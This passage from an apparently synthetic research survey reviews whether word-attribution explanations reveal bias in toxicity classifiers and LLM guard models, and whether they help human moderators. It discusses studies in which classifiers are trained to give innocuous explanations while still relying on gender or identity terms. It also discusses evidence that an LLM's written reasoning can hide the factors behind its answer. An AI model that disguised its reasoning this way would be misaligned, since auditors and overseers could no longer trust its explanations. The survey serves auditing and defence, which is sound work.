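| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that occlusion and the L2-based scores are effective at finding biased predictions. That seems right for BERT, but for Qwen3-4B the correlation is 0.32, so the score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness.

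It makes sense that occlusion does well, because deleting a word has the same effect as swapping it if the replacement has no effect. In the toy classifier, "straight" has no weight, so the occlusion score of "gay" equals the unfairness. KernelSHAP may have done badly because it used too few samples. On BERT it took 0.14 seconds per comment, compared with 0.33 for occlusion, even though it needs many more runs of the classifier to be accurate.

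The classifier's confidence may explain part of the correlation. When a classifier is very confident, both the gradient of its probability and the effect of a swap are small. "Gay" always adds 3 to the toy classifier's score, so the swap changes the probability more in the teacher comment only because that comment's probability is further from 1. An auditor could have predicted this from the two probabilities without any attribution. The researchers found that raw attributions worked better than normalised ones, which fits this explanation, since normalising removes any factor that all the words in a comment share. They did not test how well the classifier's confidence alone would have predicted unfairness.

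The auditor can also test for bias more directly by swapping identity terms and running the classifier again, usually with the same list of terms needed to compute reliance. For race, this takes one extra run per comment, while occlusion needs one for every token and took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. Attributions are more useful where a swap would produce nonsense, as when "Christian" replaces "Muslim" in a comment about Ramadan. They also seem to work with an incomplete list. When the researchers computed reliance from five pronouns but measured unfairness with 222 words per gender, the correlations barely changed.

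### Asking a language model, or a person

A language model could also judge whether a prediction is biased. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race and asked both Qwen3-4B and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, whether stereotypes or racial bias had influenced them. In a second version, they asked each model to list the five words that had most influenced the decision, and counted a prediction as biased if any of them was an identity term. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest L2 gradient on an identity term.

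| Basis for flagging | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness if flagged | Average unfairness if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| L2 gradient, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

The 86 predictions that Qwen3-4B flagged when asked directly were much fairer than the rest, so its answers were worse than flagging at random. The predictions that GPT-OSS-120B flagged were less fair than the rest, but it missed most of the unfairness. The best comparison is between the gradient and the word lists, because they flagged similar numbers of predictions, and the gradient separated unfair predictions from fair ones far better. The direct question may also have put the models at a disadvantage, because it was about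 stereotypes, while the study measures whether the probability changes after a swap. A model might have answered a question about the swap better.

In a small study, six annotators judged 48 comments about race. For each comment, they saw either three signed or three unsigned explanations. They rated from 1 to 5 how easy each explanation was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes.

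| Explanation | Correlation of bias ratings with unfairness | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient times input, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The explanation that annotators found easiest to interpret hardly helped them find bias, while the one they found most difficult to interpret was among the most useful. Four of the six annotators preferred unsigned explanations for this task. The study used only 48 comments, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Annotators never rated bias without an explanation, so the study did not measure how much the explanations improved their judgement.

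### Why a more faithful explanation may find less bias

The most faithful explanations were not the best at revealing bias. The table shows correlation with unfairness on BERT alongside average comprehensiveness.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, in points | Correlation with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.1 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.2 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.7 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 4.8 | 0.57 |
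| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.8 | 0.06 |

Across all 15 methods that the researchers applied to BERT, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.19. For Qwen3-4B, it is about 0.47, so the two are sometimes related. Wang and colleagues advise against using faithfulness scores to choose a method for bias detection. They give two reasons for the mismatch. Comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all the words, while reliance depends only on an identity term. Deleting a word is also a different change from replacing it with the name of another group.

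The signs of attribution scores can also matter. Suppose the toy classifier also subtracted 4.5 for "friend". "My gay friend is an idiot" would then have a total score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. Ranking words by signed scores puts "idiot" first, and deleting it lowers the probability to 0.03. Ranking by absolute values puts "friend" first, and deleting it raises the probability to 0.99, which gives a negative comprehensiveness. This could explain why absolute values greatly reduced the comprehensiveness of occlusion on BERT, but not why they slightly raised it on Qwen3-4B. The attribution score of "gay" is 3 with either ranking, so an auditor looking for bias could ignore the signs here without missing it.

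A further reason is that comprehensiveness depends only on how the scores rank the words within a comment. The correlation with unfairness also depends on how large the scores are from one comment to another, so doubling every score in one comment would change the correlation but not comprehensiveness.

Faithfulness can therefore still matter for finding bias, despite this result. If faithfulness means predicting the effect of a stated intervention, as Guide Labs proposed, an auditor needs an explanation that predicts the effect of swaps. Comprehensiveness measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of deletions, and an explanation can predict one well and the other badly.

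### Choosing the fairest classifier

A developer with several versions of a classifier might pick the one that relies least on identity terms. Wang and colleagues tested this strategy with seven versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, one trained normally and six debiased in different ways. They also tested it with four different prompts for each language model. They ranked the versions by average absolute reliance on identity terms in 200 to 500 validation comments, then compared this ranking with the ranking by average unfairness on test data.

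No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly on the validation data. For the language models, the direct measurement ranked the prompts perfectly. The researchers advise against using explanations to choose a classifier, and add that many explanations also take more computation.

They suggest that debiasing changes how a classifier behaves, which makes its attributions hard to compare with another classifier's. For example, the toy classifier gives "gay" a weight of 3 and "straight" a weight of 0, so its reliance on "gay" is 3 and the swap changes its score by 3. A second classifier that gives both words a weight of 4 relies more on "gay", but the swap doesn't change its score. By this measure of unfairness, the second classifier is perfectly fair, although it flags harmless comments by both gay and straight people.

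Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) could produce such a classifier. It adds copies of the training comments with the group swapped, which teaches the classifier to treat the groups alike but not to ignore their names. Within one classifier, each of the two words has the same weight in every comment, so reliance can still show which predictions are most sensitive to a swap.

### Training a classifier to rely less on group names

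The simplest way to stop a classifier from relying on identity terms is to remove them from the text, but then it cannot tell whom a comment attacks. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, instead keep the words and penalise their attributions. Training minimises

classification loss + *α* · Σ *φ*(*w*)²

where the sum runs over the identity terms *w* in the comment, *φ*(*w*) is the attribution and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. They used 25 terms, including "muslim", "gay" and "women". The attributions came from sampling-and-occlusion (SOC). Because SOC averages over different neighbouring words, a classifier can still react to a group name in combination with an insult, as long as the name has little effect in most contexts.

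They trained BERT on posts from Gab and on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They measured false alarms on *New York Times* articles that contain the identity terms, assuming that none of these articles was hateful.

| Classifier | Gab: F1 | Gab: articles not flagged | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: articles not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.679 | 77.8% | 0.554 | 92.3% |
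| Identity terms removed | 0.634 | 89.8% | 0.546 | 92.5% |
| SOC penalty, *α* = 0.1 | 0.695 | 83.2% | 0.556 | 93.9% |
| SOC penalty, *α* = 1 | 0.667 | 90.1% | 0.550 | 95.4% |

On Gab, the strong penalty reduced false alarms as much as removing the words did, and it lowered F1 by about 1 point instead of 4.5. The penalty also moved "muslim" down 1,855 places in the ranking of words by SOC score, but this is weak evidence of less bias because training had directly penalised that score. The results on the articles are better evidence because they reflect the classifier's decisions.

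Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, only partly reproduced these results. On Gab, all their F1 scores were lower than the originals, but the weak penalty again helped, raising F1 from 0.601 to 0.642 and the share of articles not flagged from 70.5% to 74.6%. On Stormfront, the strong penalty did not reduce false alarms. The share of articles not flagged fell from 91.9% to 90.9%, whereas in the original study it rose from 92.3% to 95.4%. The results also varied by several points between training runs, so the smaller gains in both studies are uncertain.

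Wang and colleagues tried the same kind of penalty with other attribution methods and chose *α* to balance accuracy with fairness. Besides individual unfairness, they measured gaps between groups in accuracy, false alarms and missed abuse. For a rate *m*, the gap is

Σ |*m*_g − mean of *m* over all groups|

with the sum over the groups *g*. For two groups this is simply the difference between their rates.

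The penalties consistently narrowed the gap in missed abuse, usually with little loss of accuracy. They also narrowed the accuracy gap for gender and all three gaps for religion, and lowered individual unfairness for race. The researchers recommend attention and the L2 norm of gradient times input as the most reliable choices. Not every measure improved, as their results for race with BERT and integrated gradients show. All figures are in percentage points, and lower is better.

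| Training | Accuracy gap | False-alarm gap | Missed-abuse gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.63 | 1.04 | 8.85 | 3.64 |
| Penalty on the L1 norm | 3.34 | 3.34 | 2.14 | 2.98 |
| Penalty on the L2 norm | 3.42 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 2.90 |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points, from 79.0%. The repeated values of 3.34 and 3.42 may be copying errors, because the published accuracy is also identical in those columns. The other figures still show a large improvement in missed abuse but a wider gap in false alarms, which silence people who mention their own group in a harmless comment.

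CDA has a similar problem. On BERT it cut individual unfairness for race from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but it widened the false-alarm gap from 0.5 to 5.9 points and the missed-abuse gap from 10.0 to 18.5. Comments about Black and white people differ in more than the group's name, so a classifier that treats the names alike can still make more mistakes on comments about one group.

A penalty is also not necessarily the best way to reduce individual unfairness. For race, penalising the L1 norm of gradient times input reduced BERT's unfairness to about 1.5 points, while CDA alone reduced it to about 0.5 and the two together reduced it to 0.001. A value this low could mean that the classifier no longer works well, because a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would have an unfairness of exactly 0. The researchers report only unfairness for the combined methods, not classification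 performance, and describe the experiments as preliminary.

### When a biased classifier has a clean explanation

Penalising attributions carries a risk. The classifier could learn to produce low scores for identity terms and go on using them. Three studies have shown that clean explanations and biased predictions can go together when someone intends it:

- Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, found that a classifier can pay almost no attention to gender words and still rely on them.
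- Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, found that LIME and SHAP can give innocuous explanations of extremely biased classifiers.
- Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *You shouldn’t trust me*, found that a model can hide its use of a sensitive feature from many popular attribution methods with little change in accuracy.

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students short biographies that a classifier had labelled "physician" or "surgeon", partly on the basis of gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention highlights, and none when they saw the misleading ones. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) concludes from Dimanov and colleagues' result that such explanations are poorly suited to assessing unfairness.

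Wang and colleagues also tested whether debiasing has the same effect unintentionally. They repeated their search for unfair predictions on BERT classifiers that they had debiased for race with attribution penalties. Occlusion and most L2-based scores still correlated with unfairness about as well as before. Attention did much worse, especially on classifiers trained with an attention penalty. Integrated gradients also became less able to detect bias in classifiers trained with gradient-based penalties. An auditor should therefore not rely on the kind of score that the developer trained the classifier to lower.

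The researchers suggest that they reached a more hopeful conclusion than Dimanov and colleagues because they tested whether higher scores went with more unfairness, instead of looking only at the size of the scores. Both results can hold because, after debiasing, the scores for identity terms may all be low enough to make the classifier look fair, while their order still shows which predictions are the least fair. An auditor can use that order to rank predictions, but may be misled by checking whether the scores are close to zero.

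This test does not refute the studies of deliberate deception, because nobody had trained these classifiers to fool an auditor. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold against adversarial manipulation. If a platform has a reason to hide bias, an auditor needs to test its decisions on ordinary comments, including pairs that differ only in the group they name.

Even those pairs can miss bias. Suppose a penalty reduces the toy classifier's weight on "gay" to 0, and the classifier learns to use "pride" instead. The attribution of "gay" and the effect of swapping it are both 0, but the classifier still flags harmless comments about a Pride march. Comparing false-alarm rates on real comments about each group would reveal the problem, if the auditor does not search only for "gay" to find those comments.

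### Does debiasing make explanations less faithful?

Debiasing could also change how faithful a classifier's explanations are. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested this on 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier, LegalBERT, predicts which articles of the human rights convention an applicant says a state has violated.

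Their method draws on a theory from psychology that people stereotype groups mainly by how warm and how competent they seem. During training, a penalty pushes apart the classifier's representations of words with opposite meanings on these two dimensions. The table gives averages over five training runs. The gaps are differences in how often the classifier predicts a violation between cases that mention certain gender or ethnicity terms and cases that don't. Explanations with lower sufficiency count as more faithful.

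| Measure | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap by gender terms | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap by ethnicity terms | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 1% of tokens | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 10% of tokens | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The penalty hardly affected accuracy or fairness, but sufficiency got worse in all five runs, while comprehensiveness stayed about the same. When the researchers paired the words at random instead of by opposite meaning, sufficiency got worse by a similar amount, so the effect is unrelated to stereotypes. They conclude that a change in explanations does not indicate a change in fairness, which has to be measured directly.

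It is less certain that the explanations became less faithful. The classifier reads up to 512 tokens, so the test keeps about 5 of them in one case and about 51 in the other, and masks the rest. Keeping more of the top words made almost no difference to sufficiency for the ordinary classifier, and it moved the debiased classifier's prediction further from the original. Both results suggest that the test mostly measured how the classifiers respond to heavily masked text. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs may make the probabilities unreliable.

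They also compare their results with a 2024 study by Brandl and colleagues, which applied five debiasing methods to cases from the same court. Those methods did not consistently make the classifiers fairer either, and sufficiency barely changed. Neither study can therefore show how successful debiasing affects explanations. CDA on toxic comments would be a better test, because it lowered individual unfairness for all the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained.

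## Do the findings hold when the moderator is a large language model?

Most classifiers in the experiments so far are versions of BERT trained on labelled comments. A platform can instead give a large language model its rules and a comment, and ask whether the comment breaks them. Attribution methods also run on such a model but may be less useful there, since Wang and colleagues found that occlusion scores tracked unfairness much less closely on Qwen3-4B than on BERT.

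### When the output is a word

A generative model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how likely it is to come next. The verdict is one of these tokens, such as "unsafe". An attribution can explain either the logit of "unsafe" or the difference between the logits of "unsafe" and "safe". An instruction like "Answer safe or unsafe" may raise both logits by 6, so its attribution is 6 for the logit of "unsafe" but 0 for the difference. The difference is usually the better choice, because it determines which verdict is more likely.

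Attribution methods also score the instruction, the policy and the markers that separate the parts of the prompt. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, found that the highest scores often went to markers such as the one that opens the text. The model's internal processing may depend on that marker, but highlighting it gives a moderator no information about the comment.

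When the prompt includes a moderation policy, the attribution scores can depend on whether the baseline keeps that policy. Suppose the score for "unsafe" is 4 if the policy forbids insults and the comment contains "idiot", and 0 otherwise. With an empty prompt as the baseline, Shapley values give 2 to the policy and 2 to "idiot". If the baseline keeps the policy and blanks out only the comment, "idiot" gets all 4. A moderator would normally want to keep the policy, since it is the same for every comment. A platform with a long policy might prefer the empty prompt, because the scores on the policy could show which rule the model applied.

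### When the model reasons first

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe this as a loop. If *S*ₖ is the text so far and *M* is the model, each step appends one token:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

Only the text carries information from one step to the next, so the input to the final step includes the model's own words. An attribution for that step therefore captures only part of how the comment led to the verdict.

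Suppose the comment is "My neighbour is an idiot", the model writes the reasoning "This insults a neighbour", and its verdict then depends only on the word "insults". An attribution for the verdict gives all the credit to "insults" and none to "idiot". Deleting "idiot" but keeping the reasoning leaves the verdict unchanged, which supports the attribution. But if the model writes new reasoning after "idiot" is deleted, it will probably mention no insult, and the verdict will change.

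Regenerating the reasoning measures the full effect of the word, but it takes a lot of computation. For a 20-word comment, with 100 tokens of reasoning and 10 samples per version to average out chance, occlusion needs about 21,000 generation steps, compared with 21 forward passes on BERT.

A large language model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it reached its answer. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan number 42 by first writing the earlier numbers in the sequence, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. It needs these numbers to compute 42, but they don't show the rule it uses. The program could even add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back, which would mislead a reader without affecting the result. This is a conceptual argument, but Levy and colleagues also cite experiments in which the written reasoning left out factors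 that had affected the answer.

It is unclear how much a moderation model's reasoning affects its verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, studied guard models, which are classifiers that screen what people send to a language model and what it replies. When a guard wrote new reasoning for the same input, its verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. A simple classifier applied to the guard's internal state was about as confident near the start of the reasoning as at the verdict. Na concludes that the verdict is largely settled before the guard reasons. The 5% figure is weak evidence for this, because new reasoning about the same input will usually support the same verdict, even if the verdict depends entirely on the reasoning.

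Inserting reasoning from a different case would be more informative. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, did something similar with their guard, LR-GUARD, which reasons in 32 learned tokens that do not correspond to words. When they replaced its internal states at those positions with states from a prompt with the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the correct verdict, so its reasoning does influence its verdict.

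People cannot read those 32 tokens, so a second component writes out the reasoning in English on request, after the verdict. An annotator checked 100 examples and found that the conclusion of this text matched the guard's verdict in 85. In the other 15, a reader would have seen reasoning that did not match the verdict.

### Comparing attribution methods on equal terms

Soft deletion measures, which blank out parts of the input in proportion to the attribution scores, can mislead when methods produce scores of different sizes. Huang and Chan (2026) show this for language models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. In the version they examine, the sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method with higher scores keeps more of the text.

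On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients kept 18 to 21. Random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with at most 0.089 for those three methods. Higher is better on this measure, so random scores appeared more faithful than real attributions, probably because they left more of the review for the model to see.

The correction raises every score *s*ᵢ to a power *α*, chosen so that the average over the *m* words equals a target *π*:

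(1/*m*) Σ *s*ᵢ^*α* = *π*

Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and a second gives them the squares, 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. The rankings are identical, but the uncorrected test keeps an average of 2 words for the first method and 1.3 for the second. With *π* = 0.5, the correction leaves the first method's scores unchanged and takes the square root of the second's, so both methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of *π* from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

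They also propose an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients. On Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness. No method was clearly best on sufficiency, and only gradient times input was among the top three for both models. The table gives averages over five datasets for a larger model, Llama 3.1-70B. Higher is better in both columns. Value Zeroing is a deletion method that blanks out each token's internal representation in turn.

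| Method | Corrected soft sufficiency | Corrected soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |

Three established methods did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM's lead over attention is tiny, and in the main experiments Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model based on its results on these same measures, an advantage the other methods did not have. Grad-ELLM also drops negative contributions, so it cannot show that a word counted against the verdict.

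The ranking also depends on the test. With ordinary deletion, Value Zeroing did best on Llama 3.1-8B and attention did best on Mistral-7B. Value Zeroing is impractical for a busy platform because it took about 45 seconds per film review, compared with 0.3 seconds for attention.

The corrected measures also compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token, so a switch from "Negative" to "negative" counts as a large change even though the verdict is the same. None of the five datasets concerns moderation. A platform could run its own planted-cue test without any training. It would add an arbitrary rule to the policy, for example that any comment containing #0 is unsafe, and check which methods find that token.

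### Words that the model lists itself

A language model can also list the words that justify its verdict. Brandl and Eberle asked four open-weight models (Gemma3-12B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B) to do this. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and judged claims about climate change against statements from Wikipedia. Brandl and Eberle compared the listed words with human highlights only for texts that the models classified correctly. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

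| Task | Average length in tokens | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| English film reviews | 21 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |

Agreement was highest for the shortest texts, but length cannot fully explain the differences. The four forced-labour rows come from the same collection of articles, yet agreement was higher where keywords such as "hours" or "violence" made the answer obvious. The climate texts are about a fifth as long as the articles, but agreement on them was among the lowest. People also found that task difficult, and their agreement with each other was only 0.36. For moderation, this suggests that a model's word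 list will look sensible on a short, openly abusive post and less sensible on a long or indirect one.

To test faithfulness on the reviews and the forced-labour articles, Brandl and Eberle masked words and measured how far the correct answer's lead over the alternative fell. Masking the words the models themselves chose caused the steepest fall, especially over the first 5–10% of tokens. These words were at least as faithful as human highlights and more faithful than LRP, which did better than gradient times input. Carvalho and colleagues had inferred the opposite for Portuguese hate speech, but their test had no random baseline for the language models.

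However, the comparison favours the words that the models listed as reasons. The models did not rank these words, so the researchers ordered them by how much masking each one changed the output, which is what the test measures. The same words had a weaker effect in random order. The words scored by LRP and gradient times input were not reordered this way, and both methods gave some of their top scores to markers that a model would never list as reasons.

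The attribution methods also highlighted words such as "Reuters" and "CNN", along with dates and place names. Brandl and Eberle see this as a different explanation strategy, focused on sources and structure. But a news agency's name could be a shortcut if its articles report forced labour more often than others. In that case, the highlight would be correct, and the model's more sensible list would hide the problem. Masking only "Reuters" would help to decide between these interpretations.

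A model can instead rewrite the text so that its own classification changes. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), the two larger models did this for at least 94% of sentiment predictions, although the approach worked less well on another task. A successful rewrite shows one change that would have reversed the decision, and anyone can check it by running the model again, but other words may also have mattered.

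### Training a model to name the right word

Developers can try to train a model to explain itself more faithfully. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used an attribution method to create training examples. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a redaction marker and found the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's prediction. They then trained the model, Tulu-2, to give that word when asked for the most important one. They trained other versions to redact the word or to replace it with one that would reverse the prediction.

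An explanation counts as faithful here if the edit it implies changes the prediction. The table gives the share of faithful explanations for tweet sentiment, using the 13B model.

| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| Redact the word | 0.110 | 0.204 |
| Replace the word | 0.303 | 0.595 |

Training on the correct labels did not produce these gains. Results on two other tasks were more mixed. On inference between sentences, for example, the 13B model's share of faithful replacements fell from 0.243 to 0.192. However, models trained in one style also tended to improve in the others, which suggests they learned more than a fixed answer format.

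The targets and the test both rely on changing one word, so the trained model is largely learning to predict occlusion scores. This could still be useful, because one answer takes less compute than running the model once for every word. But it has the same weaknesses as occlusion, so when either of two insults is enough for the verdict, the target may be an arbitrary word.

The test can also reject an explanation that names the most important word. In "My gay neighbour is an idiot", the toy classifier relies most on "idiot", but without that word the probability of "toxic" is still 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5 the label would stay the same, so naming "idiot" would count as unfaithful. Even the 13B model's training targets for tweets passed the test only 30% of the time, so 0.255 may be close to the highest score possible for single-word explanations.

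### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Current guard models could in principle use context to avoid the toy classifier's mistake. XSTest checks whether they do, with prompts such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" It contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). How often each guard was wrong can be calculated from these counts and the precision and recall that Islam and colleagues collected.

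| Guard | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 6.8% | 22.5% |
| ARBITER | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| LR-GUARD | 4.0% | 4.5% |

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduced ARBITER, which writes out a harmless and a harmful reading of the prompt and compares them. ARBITER flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts and LR-GUARD flagged 10, so the difference means little. Both did far better than a filter that reacted to every alarming word. Llama Guard 3 flagged even fewer safe prompts, but it missed a fifth of the unsafe ones.

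Other recent guards do worse on tests of this kind. *PGuard* (2026) reports average false-alarm rates over XSTest and a second collection, OR-Bench. The best version of its guard flagged 6% of harmless queries, and other versions flagged about 14–15%. Two competitors, NExT-Guard and SIREN, flagged 17% and 22%. So surface words probably still mislead some guards, although a false alarm alone does not prove that the alarming word caused it. Replacing "bomb" with "fail" and rerunning the guard would test this directly.

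Low error rates on XSTest also don't show that a guard treats identity terms fairly. On another test set, ARBITER and LR-GUARD both had a perfect F1 on hate speech, but their lowest F1 was on stereotypes and discrimination (0.87 and 0.85). An auditor would still need to test pairs such as "I am a gay teacher" and "I am a straight teacher".

### Do small classifiers still matter?

Na's experiments suggest that large models have not made small classifiers obsolete, so most of the findings about BERT may still be of practical interest. Na trained LeanGuard, a guard model with 395 million parameters, from ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. LeanGuard's average F1 over public benchmarks was 82.9. GuardReasoner, which reasons before deciding, scored 82.1 with about 1 billion parameters and 82.5 with about 3 billion. Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth as much computing power.

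ModernBERT is newer than the models behind GuardReasoner, which may explain part of the result, so Na also trained one Llama model with and without reasoning on the same data. Both versions had an F1 score of 81.4, so reasoning did not improve accuracy. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught only 44.8% of harmful ones, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na also notes that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and that it might help with a policy that has several interacting rules.

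Large guards still outperform small ones in some comparisons. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced LEG, whose largest version has 304 million parameters. In the later comparison by Islam and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter LR-GUARD beat LEG in all nine combinations of training and test data. The gap in F1 ranged from 0.4 to 7.6 points and was widest when the guards were trained on one dataset and tested on conversations from another. Small guards are therefore competitive mainly when a platform has training data that resemble its own traffic.

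LEG also highlights the words that make a prompt unsafe. It learned this from GPT-4o-mini's labels, so agreement with such labels measures plausibility, as with ExpNet. Separate parts of LEG produce the verdict and the highlights. The two parts share most of the network, but the verdict does not depend on the highlights, so the highlights need the same faithfulness tests as any others.

Attribution is simpler for guards like LeanGuard than for a prompted language model because there is no policy text or written reasoning to account for. The earlier findings therefore remain relevant, but the ranking of methods may not carry over from BERT to ModernBERT. A platform that deploys a ModernBERT guard would need to repeat the planted-cue tests before relying on its highlights.

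## Do word highlights help moderators and the people they moderate?

Highlights are meant to help people make decisions, such as when a moderator judges whether a flagged comment breaks the rules. Even a perfectly faithful highlight is of little use if it does not improve the decision. Researchers have tested whether highlights improve decisions with crowdworkers and, less often, with professional moderators.

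### Catching a classifier's mistakes

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked 108 crowdworkers for their opinions of 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They then asked 480 other crowdworkers to guess what share of the first group had found each comment toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. Each worker judged 48 comments and earned five cents for every correct guess.

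The researchers deliberately chose many comments that their classifier got wrong, so it picked the correct range for only 37.5% of the comments in the study, compared with 86% of ordinary comments. Highlights that merely persuaded people to follow the classifier would therefore have made their judgments less accurate. To help, the highlights had to let people tell the classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

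One part of the classifier network selected the words to highlight, and the other made a prediction from those words alone. A second version kept only the most informative passage, and a third highlighted keywords that a separate linear classifier had learned to associate with toxicity.

| What workers saw with the comment | Correct | Too low | Too high | Agreed with classifier | Seconds per comment |
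|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and one passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

The paper calls the errors false negatives and false positives. But these add up to 100% with the correct guesses in each row, so they must be the shares of guesses that were too low and too high.

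Workers who saw the classifier's prediction agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights changed neither their agreement nor their accuracy. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Seeing the prediction alone slowed workers down by 1.7 seconds per comment, but highlights removed that delay.

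When people saw highlights without a prediction, they underestimated toxicity more often (35.3% of guesses, up from 27.6%) and overestimated it less often. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxicity elsewhere. People who saw highlights were also more willing to accept predictions of "non-toxic", which came with little or no highlighting. This could be a serious problem with indirect hate, where a classifier may highlight nothing.

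Workers did about as well with the keyword version, whose highlights did not come from the classifier whose predictions they saw, as with highlights of the words that classifier had used. This is only weak evidence that people ignore faithfulness, because the researchers did not select comments on which the two versions differed, and about half of the comments had little or no highlighting in either version.

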